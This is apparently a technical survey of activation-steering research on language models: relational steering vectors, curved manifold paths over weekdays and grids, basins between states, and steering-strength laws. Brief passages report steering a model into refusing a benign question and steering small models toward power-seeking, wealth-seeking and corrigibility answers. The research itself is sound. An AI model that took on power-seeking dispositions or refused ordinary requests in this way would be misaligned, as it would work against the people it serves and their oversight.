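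| Alternative | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of the same length | 0.0002 | 0.0053 | 0.0091 |
| Trained direction, reversed | 0.0003 | 0.0075 | 0.0122 |

All six 95% intervals exclude zero, so the direction does have a functional effect with new names, but the effect is tiny. A change of 0.0122 in a logit gap changes the odds between two answers by about 1.2%, which would flip the answer only if the two were almost tied. The average gaps in the grid experiment were roughly a thousand times as large as that change.

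Shu then applied one fixed vector, at the same strength, to two prompt formats. The plain format reads "Rachel is orange. Simon is purple. The color of Rachel is". The coded format first states that crimson and cherry mean red and that navy and denim mean blue. It then describes the two people and asks for one person's colour category. The edit adds the vector when the colours match and subtracts it when they differ. This table gives the change in G, in thousandths of a logit.

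| Model | Trained vector, plain | Trained vector, coded | Random vector, plain | Random vector, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.039 | +0.065 | −0.081 | −0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 | +3.04 | −2.23 | +10.38 | +3.47 |
| Llama 3.2 | +3.95 | +1.45 | −7.00 | −0.96 |

In Qwen2.5, the trained vector favours the right answer in the plain format and the wrong one in the coded format, and both intervals exclude zero. An arbitrary choice of labels can't explain the reversal, because swapping which colour counts as positive flips the signs of a, b and the logit difference together, leaving ab and G unchanged.

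The cause of the reversal is less clear. The coded prompts are more than twice as long, use different wording, and have red and blue as answers instead of orange and purple. Only one of the three models showed the reversal. In both formats, a random vector of the same length moved G further in Qwen2.5 than the trained vector did, so the size of the effect is not evidence that the trained direction is special.

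### Unequal sensitivity

Shu explains how such a reversal is possible by looking at how strongly the later layers respond in each version. Only the four versions with different colours count toward G, and ab is −1 in all of them, so the edit pushes their hidden states in the same direction.

Suppose this push always raises the logit of blue by 2 relative to red. It helps when blue is right and hurts equally when red is right. Each colour is right in two of the four versions, so the average effect is zero. Now suppose the push still favours blue in every version, but by different amounts. The table shows how much the right answer gains in each case, using made-up numbers much larger than the measured effects.

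| Facts | Question about | Right answer | Equal response | Stronger when blue is right | Stronger when red is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lina red, Niko blue | Lina | Red | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Lina red, Niko blue | Niko | Blue | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Lina blue, Niko red | Lina | Blue | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Lina blue, Niko red | Niko | Red | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Average | | | 0 | +1 | −1 |

The same push can therefore help or hurt selection on average, even if it favours blue in every single version. For a small edit, the general result is

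β_G = κ_BR − κ_AR

Here β_G is the rate at which G changes as the edit gets stronger, and κ is the sensitivity of the logit difference to the vector in a given version. The two terms on the right measure how κ varies with the product of the question and each person's colour (br and ar). If κ is the same in all eight versions, both terms are zero and the edit has no first-order effect on G.

This formula is an algebraic identity that holds for any vector, including a random one. It explains why the sign can differ between settings, but not why it changed in Qwen2.5.

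Shu measured β_G on a third set of prompts, which say what colour each person wears, using each name pair's own relational component instead of the fixed vector. β_G was +5.2 thousandths of a logit per unit of edit in Qwen2.5, −7.4 in Llama 3.2, and indistinguishable from zero in GPT-2. Consistent with these signs, removing half the component lowered G by 1.9 thousandths of a logit in Qwen2.5 and raised it by 3.7 in Llama 3.2. Llama's β_G has the opposite sign from the one the fixed vector gave in the other two formats, but the reversal is less clear than the one in Qwen2.5 because both the prompts and the vector changed.

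### Pathways that oppose each other

An edit in the middle of a model can affect the answer through many routes. Shu separated some of them by fixing the last-token outputs of selected late attention layers and MLPs to their values without the edit. MLPs are the part of each layer that processes each token separately.

In Llama 3.2, β_G was −13.369 thousandths of a logit with the selected MLPs held and −0.685 with the selected attention layers held as well. The difference, about −12.68, is the effect that passes through the selected attention layers but not the selected MLPs. Similar subtractions give the effects through the other routes.

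| Route | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Through neither set | +4.165 | −0.685 |
| Through attention only | +4.200 | −12.683 |
| Through MLPs only | −2.540 | −0.065 |
| Through both | −0.633 | +6.008 |
| Total | +5.193 | −7.425 |

In Llama 3.2, the attention-only route works strongly against the right answer, and the route through both sets cancels almost half of that effect. In Qwen2.5, the MLP-only route offsets part of the positive effect of the other routes. When contributions oppose each other, a change in one can reverse the sign of the total.

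A single component can also have opposing effects. Attention layer 23 in Qwen2.5 contributed +2.3 when the relevant fact came first and −2.3 when it came second. Its average contribution was close to zero, so looking only at the average would have hidden both effects.

The selected attention layers also transmitted random vectors, with effects of similar size, so they aren't a circuit reserved for this relation. Shu did not trace the routes in the plain and coded formats. Given the decomposition, a shift in the balance between routes is a plausible cause of the reversal in Qwen2.5, but this hasn't been tested.

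### Position and direction

The steering results in the 8-billion-parameter models suggest that a state's position in a relational subspace can determine the answer. If so, the effect of a given movement should depend on the question. Moving Berlin from (2, 2) toward (2, 1), for example, makes it a better match for a question about Jose's birthplace and a worse match for one about his home, so it should raise Berlin's logit on the first question and lower it on the second. Shu adds that the effect can also reverse when the format changes but the kind of question stays the same, though the evidence is one small reversal in one model.

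This gives paired prompts an advantage over a direction taken from other texts. The clean state comes from the same question in the same format, so the later layers receive something close to what they would normally process there. A direction taken from other texts needs testing in each new setting, even if it represents the same relation. A useful experiment would be to apply the step from birthplace to home, unchanged, to plain and coded versions of the same passages and count how often the answer changes to the expected city.

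## Curved paths through many related states

Some sets of answers, such as the days of the week, have an order. A path that moves a model's answer from Monday to Thursday either passes through Tuesday and Wednesday or skips them. Birthplace and home, by contrast, are separate relations, and no text could mention a relation halfway between them.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden states for questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" form seven clusters that lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. A straight line between two clusters cuts through the middle of the circle, where the model's own states rarely fall.

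### Across the circle and around it

If the seven days sit at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line (the chord) between Monday and Thursday is cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre, while the midpoint of the arc is 1 from the centre.

| Day | Distance from the chord's midpoint | Distance from the arc's midpoint |
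|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Monday, Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Friday, Sunday | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 |

The chord's midpoint is only slightly closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to the other days, so no day is clearly favoured. The arc's midpoint is much closer to those two days than to any other.

To see how this could affect the output, suppose each day's logit is 10 times the dot product of the state with that day's position, and all unrelated words together have a fixed logit of 3. Halfway along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday each get about 50% of the probability. Halfway along the chord, they each get 19% and the unrelated words get 52%. The unrelated words together are more likely than any single day on the chord from α = 0.38 to α = 0.62.

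Even then, this rule ranks Tuesday and Wednesday above the other days in the middle of the chord, whereas a real model can skip them, possibly because real states extend beyond a plane and part of each state may be specific to its day. Halfway between Monday and Thursday, that part would be half Monday's and half Thursday's, with nothing from Tuesday.

### Fitting one curve to states and another to outputs

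Wurgaft and colleagues tested curved paths on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. The weekday questions pair each of the seven days with each addition from one to seven, for 49 prompts. The age questions give Alice's age, say how much older Bob is, and ask for Bob's age.

For each prompt, they recorded the last token's state at layer 28 of 32 and reduced it to 64 components. They then averaged the states of all prompts with the same answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" contribute to the same average. Finally, they fitted a spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through every average.

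A second curve was fitted to the model's outputs. Each output lists the probability of each possible answer and the total probability of all other words. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance, ‖√p − √q‖ / √2, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For weekdays, this curve is also a loop. When the model answers Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday.

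To compare paths, Wurgaft and colleagues moved from one average state to another in 50 steps, for up to 50 pairs of answers per task. At each step, they patched the state into the last token of 16 prompts and averaged the resulting outputs. They then measured how far this average, p, was from the nearest point q on the natural output curve, using the distance −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). If the natural output gives Tuesday a probability of 100% and the patched output gives it 50%, the distance is 0.35.

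The table's first two numeric columns show how well distances between states correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two show the total departure.

| Task | Along the state curve | Straight between states | Departure, manifold steering | Departure, linear steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
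| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, linear steering departed 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as manifold steering did. Manifold steering kept the days in order, while linear steering jumped between distant days. Near the midpoint of the path, linear steering also sometimes gave unrelated words more probability than any single answer.

Some of this success follows from how the curve is constructed. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, and patching in an average Tuesday state should produce Tuesday. The results between the averages are the informative ones.

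The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Distance along a curve is the sum of the distances between neighbouring points. If those points are about equally spaced on each curve, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of steps between two answers, so they correlate almost perfectly whatever the curves' shapes. Even states scattered at random in a high-dimensional space would give this result if a curve joined them in alphabetical order.

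### Working backwards from outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing 20 distributions along the natural output curve and searching for states that would produce them when patched in. The search started from a straight line and could change 32 of the 64 components.

The resulting paths bent toward the curve fitted to the states. On a measure of fit where 1 means a path lies on the curve, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the search didn't use the fitted curve and began away from it.

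But the result applies to layer 28, where the last token's state is probably close to the answer. With so few layers left, it would be surprising if states and outputs had very different shapes. Kobrosly's grid experiment has the opposite problem, since its patch is close to the input.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small video model to predict the next frame as a car rocks its way out of a valley. Along the curved path, the decoded frames show the car moving smoothly up the hill, whereas along the straight path it blurs and then jumps to its destination. Distances along the state and output curves again had a correlation of 0.99, but that figure means less here because the two geometries match partly by construction. The "output" is a distribution over positions that they calculated from the distance between a state and the average states.

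### Path shape or size of patch

The two steering methods differ in more than the shape of their paths. Manifold steering replaces only the 64 fitted components and leaves the rest of the prompt's state unchanged. Linear steering replaces all 4,096 numbers in the state with a mixture of two averages, so it loses whatever is specific to the prompt. This loss alone could make linear steering's outputs less natural.

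In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran both the spline and the straight line within the same 64 components, and most of the difference between them disappeared. The departure on weekdays was 0.1011 for the spline and 0.1014 for the straight line. The spline did slightly better on letters (0.0232 against 0.0261) and slightly worse on months and ages.

This is not a conclusive refutation, because neither path steered the model well. In the weekday test, the model's top answer was a day at only 4 to 5% of the steps, and it was the target day at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that days normally receive 74% of the probability on the prompts Wurgaft and colleagues used. The re-run used the instruction-tuned version of the model, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

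The re-run does support the claim about order, since on ages the spline produced 95% of the expected in-between answers at some step. The available evidence shows that a fitted curve can lead through neighbouring answers, but not how much of its advantage in naturalness comes from its shape. Measuring that would require running both paths with the same components in a set-up where both reach the target.

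### Steering on a graph learned from the prompt

Models learn the order of the days of the week in training. The closest case to relational configurations is a task from earlier work by Park and colleagues, where the model has to learn the structure from the prompt. Common nouns such as "film" and "rain" occupy the nodes of a hidden 5-by-5 grid. The prompt is a random walk of 2,048 nouns, each a neighbour of the one before. Only this order indicates which nouns are neighbours. A model that has learned the grid gives most of the next-word probability to neighbours of the current noun. On a larger graph, a 9-by-9 cylinder, Llama 3.1 8B gave neighbours more than 80% of the probability.

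Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the last-token states for each node and fitted a smooth surface through the averages, using the nodes' known coordinates. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances on the corresponding output surface for both graphs. Straight-line distances correlated at 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder.

The surface also allowed separate control of the two coordinates. Moving along one shifted the model's horizontal position on the grid but barely changed its vertical position, and moving along the other did the reverse. Linear steering again jumped between distant nodes.

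On an ideal cylinder, a straight path along the length stays on the surface and passes through every node on the way. A straight path between nodes four steps apart around the circumference should fail, because four of the nine steps cover 160 degrees and the chord's midpoint is only 0.17 of the radius from the axis. The 5-by-5 grid doesn't close into a loop, but its fitted surface bulges like part of a sphere. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the bulge to the walk visiting inner nodes more often than outer ones.

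These experiments move the model's position within a fixed set of links. "Film" and "rain" stay neighbours throughout, whereas the YES/NO grid experiment changes the links themselves. A closer test of steering between two relational configurations would use two walks over the same nouns, with different neighbours in each, and steer from the states of one walk toward those of the other. The model's next-word predictions would show which links it was following at each step.

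Fitting a surface to whole configurations would be harder. If each of eight rows can link to any of eight columns, there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible maps, far too many to compute an average for each. Controlling links separately suggests a way around this, since each row's link might have its own coordinates. The graph experiments don't show whether links combine that simply.

### How a choice of geometry determines the path

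Wurgaft and colleagues treat steering as a search for the shortest path between two states. Which path is shortest depends on how one measures length. For a path π(t), the length is

L = ∫₀¹ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt

The matrix G determines the length of a small step, which can depend on where the step is taken and in which direction. Three choices of G give three geometries.

| Geometry | Cost matrix | Which steps are expensive |
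|---|---|---|
| Flat | G = I | All steps of the same size cost the same |
| Density-based | G = I / (a·p(h) + b) | Steps through states the model rarely produces |
| Output-based | G = JᵀgJ + εI | Steps that change the output a lot |

In a flat geometry, the shortest path is a straight line. In the density-based geometry, p(h) is the density of natural states around h, and a and b are constants. On the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday has a flat length of 2.69, and the chord has a flat length of 1.95. The arc is therefore the shorter path in the density-based geometry if that geometry makes steps off the circle more than 1.38 times as long as steps on it.

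In the output-based geometry, J describes how a small change in each component of the state affects the output, and g measures distances between outputs. The small term εI gives a slight length to steps that don't affect the output.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) explains that distances between hidden states depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Multiplying one component by 10 and dividing the weights that use it by 10 would change these distances but not the model's predictions. Output-based distances don't have this problem, which is one argument for using them. They can also be very different from flat distances. *Prompt Geometry* (2026) cites a study of GPT-2 in which the cost matrices for the two kinds of distance differed by more than 97% and only a few percent of the dimensions had much influence on the output.

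*FishBack* (2026) applies the idea to a single steering step. The step should be proportional to M⁻¹q, where q is the direction in which a measure of some concept rises fastest and M is the cost matrix. For example, if q is (1, 1) and M weights the second component four times as heavily as the first, the step is proportional to (1, 0.25). Ordinary steering with a fixed vector sets M = I, so in this example it moves equally in both components.

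However, under an output-based geometry alone, the shortest path from a pure "Monday" output to a pure "Thursday" output mixes the two days and skips Tuesday and Wednesday. Its Hellinger length is 1.11, compared with 3.33 for the path through pure "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" outputs. The longer path makes sense only if the path must also stay close to outputs the model produces naturally. Wurgaft and colleagues impose this condition by following the fitted output curve. When they dropped the condition in the video model, the recovered path left the curve of natural states.

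### Learning the geometry without labelled answers

Fitting a spline requires knowing the answer to every prompt and choosing an order for the answers. Oozeer and colleagues avoid both requirements by training a small neural network to compress each state into a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. They then search numerically for a path that is short by this measure. Their method still requires a list of the possible answer words.

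The next table compares the learned paths with the 64-component spline or straight line, whichever had the lower departure. The spline and the straight line end at the same point, so the target answer has the same final probability on both.

| Task | Departure, learned path | Departure, 64-component path | Target probability, learned path | Target probability, 64-component path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
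| Weekdays | 0.0085 | 0.1011 | 0.202 | 0.049 |
| Months | 0.0456 | 0.1116 | 0.467 | 0.128 |
| Letters | 0.0352 | 0.0232 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| Ages | 0.5308 | 0.1882 | 0.785 | 0.138 |

The learned paths gave the target more probability on every task. They were more natural on weekdays and months but less natural on letters and ages. They produced only 28% of the in-between letters and 14% of the in-between ages, compared with 63% of the in-between weekdays. This may be because directly mixing the outputs for two distant ages is a much shorter path than passing through the dozens of ages between them.

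After training, each path took about 30 seconds of GPU time to compute. The exact output-based measure took about three minutes per path. A straight line or a spline needs only a simple formula.

The learned path replaces all 4,096 numbers, so the comparison again confounds the path's shape with the patch's size. When Oozeer and colleagues trained networks on the 64 components instead, none of the 22 runs did noticeably better than a straight line. They acknowledge the confound and call for a full-state version of the simpler paths.

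That control also matters because the learned weekday paths may be nearly straight. On weekdays, the exact and learned measures gave paths that differed by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, which Oozeer and colleagues take as evidence that the network is a good substitute for the exact measure. But both searches start from a straight line, so the paths would agree just as well if neither search had moved far from it. The advantage on weekdays might then come entirely from replacing the full state. Against this, Wurgaft and colleagues found that straight full-state paths sometimes led to unrelated words, while every step of the learned weekday paths gave a day as the top answer.

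### Curved steering without an order

For some behaviours, only the two extremes are labelled. For these, *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a polynomial kernel, which in effect adds squares and products of a state's components as extra features. The method moves the state in a straight line in this expanded feature space and then converts it back, which gives a curved path in the original space.

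Kernel features can only be converted back into a state approximately. For example, if a state is a single number x with features (x, x²), the states −1 and 1 have features (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The midpoint of those features is (0, 1), but no x has those features, so the method has to find an approximate match. The method also restores the part of the original state that the kernel features don't capture.

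Raval and colleagues compared this method with a fixed steering vector on two small models. For each of four behaviours, they measured how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the answer matching the behaviour in a two-option question.

| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
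| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |

Curved steering won seven of these eight comparisons. The advantage did not carry over to open-ended writing, where another language model scored the responses for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness. Curved steering won three of those comparisons, tied one and lost four. In the Llama model, it raised the rudeness score by 26.1 points, while linear steering raised it by 85.7.

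The method also needs more data and computation. Raval and colleagues generated datasets of 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for it, and the model has to convert its state to kernel features and back for every token. For relational configurations, the more basic limitation is that the experiments include no known states between the two ends. They show that a curve can sometimes push a behaviour further, but not that the states along it have meanings of their own.

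### What lies between two answers

A spline provides a state for every point between Tuesday and Wednesday, whether or not the model uses those states. Gupta and colleagues looked for something these states might represent. Time of day is a natural candidate because late Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than early Tuesday is.

In prompts that named an hour and a day, the hour moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the state by similar amounts to the hour. Gupta and colleagues then steered the state halfway toward a neighbouring day and asked the model to predict when a train leaves. The predicted hour hardly changed, but a step of the same size off the circle, based on the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

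Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between weekday states either, and ordinary web text also left them mostly empty, with the states forming seven clusters. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they steered at layer 2, the output also changed in steps, but it changed more smoothly at layer 28, the layer Wurgaft and colleagues used. The smooth transitions may therefore reflect how the last layers blend finished answers more than how the model represents days in earlier layers.

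Uncertainty may have its own direction. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday questions for Llama 3.1 70B by the size of the addition, from 1–5 up to 16–20. The model was less certain when the additions were larger. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles resembled a curved cylinder. In the first three groups, steering around a circle still moved through the days in order, but the probability was more spread out in each successive group.

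*MAxBench* (2026) proposes a general test for fitted curves. The test samples points between neighbouring averages, patches them into the model, and checks whether every output is a valid value of the concept and whether the outputs together cover all the values. This would catch a curve that runs through meaningless states, but a model that switched abruptly from Tuesday to Wednesday could still pass.

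A model may also arrange related states in an orderly way before it can use that arrangement. According to *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), the geometry of numbers and months in OLMo-2-7B forms long before the model learns to step through them.

The path also depends on the order of the answers. A spline through the weekdays in the wrong order would be just as smooth, but it would pass through them in that order. Wurgaft and colleagues took the order of weekdays and months from the angles of the average states, but supplied it themselves for letters, ages and graphs. Relational configurations usually have no single order. If two maps differ in four links, there are 14 mixed maps between them and 24 orders in which to change the links one at a time.

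The tasks are also simple in that each output is a single next-token distribution over the concept's possible values. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they did not test abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, or quantities that a model works out on the way to a different answer. The map in the YES/NO grid is such a quantity, since the model has to use it to choose a description.

### When the endpoint is enough

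A straight path is enough if only the endpoint matters. It also works if the concept lies along a straight line, as Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out. Kobrosly's linear path could restore the clean answer on the YES/NO grid because the experiment tested only which of two maps the model would choose, so the states in between didn't have to represent other maps.

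The intermediate states matter when the aim is to stop partway. Suppose an experimenter wants to move an age from 36 toward 91 and stop at 50. A straight path may never produce 50, while a spline through the average states will. But the experimenter needs the average state for 50 to fit that spline, and could patch that state in directly instead.

A curve is more useful if it can reach answers that were not used to fit it. This would be easy to test with ages by fitting the spline to every fifth age and checking whether it produces the four ages between each pair. For relational configurations, one could fit a surface to the states for some of the 14 mixed maps, then check whether other states on that surface make the model choose the descriptions of the remaining maps.

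## Whether the answer changes gradually or suddenly

Each step along a steering path may change the output by about the same amount, or a few steps may cause nearly all of the change. Most experiments on this question use inputs that don't differ in a relation, but they move hidden states in the same way.

### Flat stretches and a jump

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the last token's hidden state after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. At each of 50 points along the path, they measured how far the model's final state had moved from its value at the start of the path. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", for which the model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a" respectively.

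In Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the output barely changed near either end of this path and jumped in between. The logit difference between the two top predictions followed a similar curve. For pairs of prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curves were nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, meaning sets of states that lead to almost the same output. They interpret this as similar prompts sharing a region and dissimilar prompts occupying different ones.

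They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages through five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. They also became sharper during training, since models with random weights produced nearly straight curves. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

Most of the jump must come from training rather than from the geometry of the path. Each layer rescales a state before processing it, so direction matters more than length. A straight path between two perpendicular states of equal length changes direction twice as fast at its midpoint as at its ends, which could bend the curve in any model. But untrained models rescale states too, and their curves were nearly straight.

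The test with unrelated passages is narrow because it changes only the last token's state. The rest of the first passage stays in place, so the endpoint doesn't reproduce the model's run on the second passage and is closer to replacing the last word of a text with a random one. The patch also comes very early in the model. When it was made after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still jumped clearly near the middle.

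For the YES/NO grid, these results make a fairly sharp transition plausible, because each changed marker swaps one word for another at an early layer. They are less informative about tokens such as "Ann", which appear in both prompts and differ only in what they are linked to.

### Basins and the barriers between them

A straight path can change a state's length as well as its direction. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, avoided this by moving states around a circle:

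γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x is a state the model produced, x̂ is its direction, and u is a perpendicular direction of length 1. Every point on the circle is as far from the origin as x. They passed the circle through a block of layers and measured its speed, their term for how far the block's output moves for each small step in angle. The layers squeeze neighbouring states together where the speed is low and pull them apart where it is high. A basin is a low-speed stretch with faster stretches on either side.

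When a circle passed through the states of two tokens from ordinary text, each state tended to have its own basin, separated by a barrier of high speed. For comparison, Finlayson and colleagues made artificial states with the same averages and spread as real ones, and pairs of these generally shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The contrast appeared only after several layers.

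Artificial states also became more like real ones as they moved through the model. They shrank at many layers, which real states rarely do, but after further layers they grew at close to the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign of error correction, in which successive layers push unusual states back toward the kind the model normally handles.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also finds that models treat some directions preferentially, but warns that flat stretches may have other causes. Models might have learned to be robust to small changes without correcting errors. Or natural states might lie on a lower-dimensional surface, with later layers moving stray states back onto it. The term "basin" therefore describes how the output responds without implying a cause.

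### Steering across a barrier

If natural states sit in separate basins, steering might work by pushing a state over the barrier between them. Finlayson and colleagues looked for such basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct, along a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. Many tokens had two basins along that direction, one containing states from refusals and the other containing states from ordinary answers. When they moved only the first token of the model's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the tokens that followed also fell in the refusal basin.

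The numbers come from steering English text toward Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average states of Chinese and English Wikipedia text at layer 16. The experiment compared one fixed strength for all tokens with an adaptive rule that moves each token's state to the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. The table gives the percentage of next tokens that were in Chinese or in another script. The rest, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

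| Steering strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, other script | Other web text, Chinese | Other web text, other script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The last row is an upper bound because its strengths were chosen after seeing the results. The adaptive rule closes about 9% of the gap between tuned steering and this bound on Wikipedia, and about 40% on other web text. The paper's headline figure, a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens, is the relative drop from 8.2% to 6.6% on the other web text.

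The gains are real but don't establish that basins explain them, because any rule that adjusts to each token might beat a fixed strength. An obvious comparison would be to move every state to the average Chinese position along the steering direction, which adapts to each token without measuring speed.

The results of these experiments may also not apply to links between items. In some of the experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed the preceding text, which left almost no context for attention to use, but a link exists only in that text. They also expect a more complicated picture for very similar states, such as the same token in slightly different contexts, and "Ann" in two prompts that give her different foods is such a case.

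### Linear log-odds and an S-curve in probability

Probabilities can change suddenly without a barrier, even when the logits change at a steady rate, because probabilities are a nonlinear function of logits.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied this with questions that ask a model whether it would say a certain statement. Some statements fit a persona, such as a narcissist. The model can move toward the persona because the prompt contains examples of matching answers, or because the experimenter adds a steering vector. They propose that the two effects add up in the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the matching answer:

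log-odds = a·m + b + γNˢ

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count. The exponent s is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before. In the paper's Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior belief and examples supply evidence.

The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and s = 0.5.

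| Strength m | Log-odds, no examples | Probability | Log-odds, four examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −3 | 4.7% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | −1 | 26.9% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 1 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 3 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 5 | 99.3% |

Each step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the probability changes most near 50%, as with the logit gap between Ann and Pete. The persona reaches a probability of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, at 16 examples without steering, about 7 at a strength of 1, and about 2 at a strength of 2.

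Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each dataset and model. In both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged over five personas. The formula holds only for steering strengths from roughly −3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. At much larger strengths, the probability drifted to 50%, even with many examples in the prompt.

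These fits use averages over 100 sampled prompts. If the answer to each prompt flipped abruptly at its own steering strength, and those strengths were spread out, the average would still be a smooth S-curve. Bigelow and colleagues note that their model fits averages better than raw data. So the law predicts the average answer across many prompts, but doesn't show that any one answer changes gradually. Janiak and colleagues plotted jumps for single pairs, so their plots don't have this problem.

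The two findings also concern different quantities. Linear log-odds explain an S-curve in probability, but not the jump Janiak and colleagues observed in the logit difference itself. The disagreement may come from the difference in interventions. Bigelow and colleagues added a shared vector at layer 12 of 32, while Janiak and colleagues replaced one word's state with another's after the first layer. No one seems to have tried both interventions on the same prompts.

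### What this implies for a path between paired prompts

In the earlier example of Ann and Pete, the logit gap runs from −6 on the corrupt prompt to +8 on the clean one. If the gap rises in proportion to the path fraction α, Ann's share of the two names' combined probability climbs from 10% at α = 0.27 to 90% at α = 0.59. Most of the change in probability therefore happens within about a third of the path, even though the logit gap rises at a constant rate. If the gaps at both ends were twice as large, the same change would take half as much of the path. The probability will therefore change more abruptly in a model that is more confident at both ends.

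Behaviour recovery uses logits, so a steady response gives a straight line and any S-shape needs another explanation.

Kobrosly's coupled scores for the grid allow a rough estimate of how suddenly the answer changes. If behaviour and geometry recovery followed the same S-curve, centred on the middle of the path, the linear path's scores would imply that recovery rises from 10% to 90% of its final value over about 35% of the path in the 70B model and 37% in the 405B model. That rise would take 80% of the path at a constant rate and almost none in an abrupt jump, so the transition would be distinct but not abrupt.

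The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape. Plotting the logit gap for each pair from the released results would test it.

### Answers that rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive response curves mathematically in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. Their simplified model multiplies a hidden state by a matrix to get the logits, with no layers in between. In this model, each token's logit changes linearly with the strength of the added steering vector, at a rate that differs from token to token.

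For example, a vector that steers toward happiness might give three words these logits at strength t: 4 for "table", 2 + t for "pleased" and −2 + 2t for "ecstatic".

| Strength | "table" | "pleased" | "ecstatic" | Both happy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 3 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 79% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |

The logit of "pleased" rises throughout, but its probability peaks and then falls because the logit of "ecstatic" rises faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and fall in this way, while the total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. They agree with Bigelow and colleagues about the overall shape. But in the example, the combined log-odds of the two happy words rise by 3.3 over the first half of the path and 4.8 over the second, so the log-odds aren't exactly linear.

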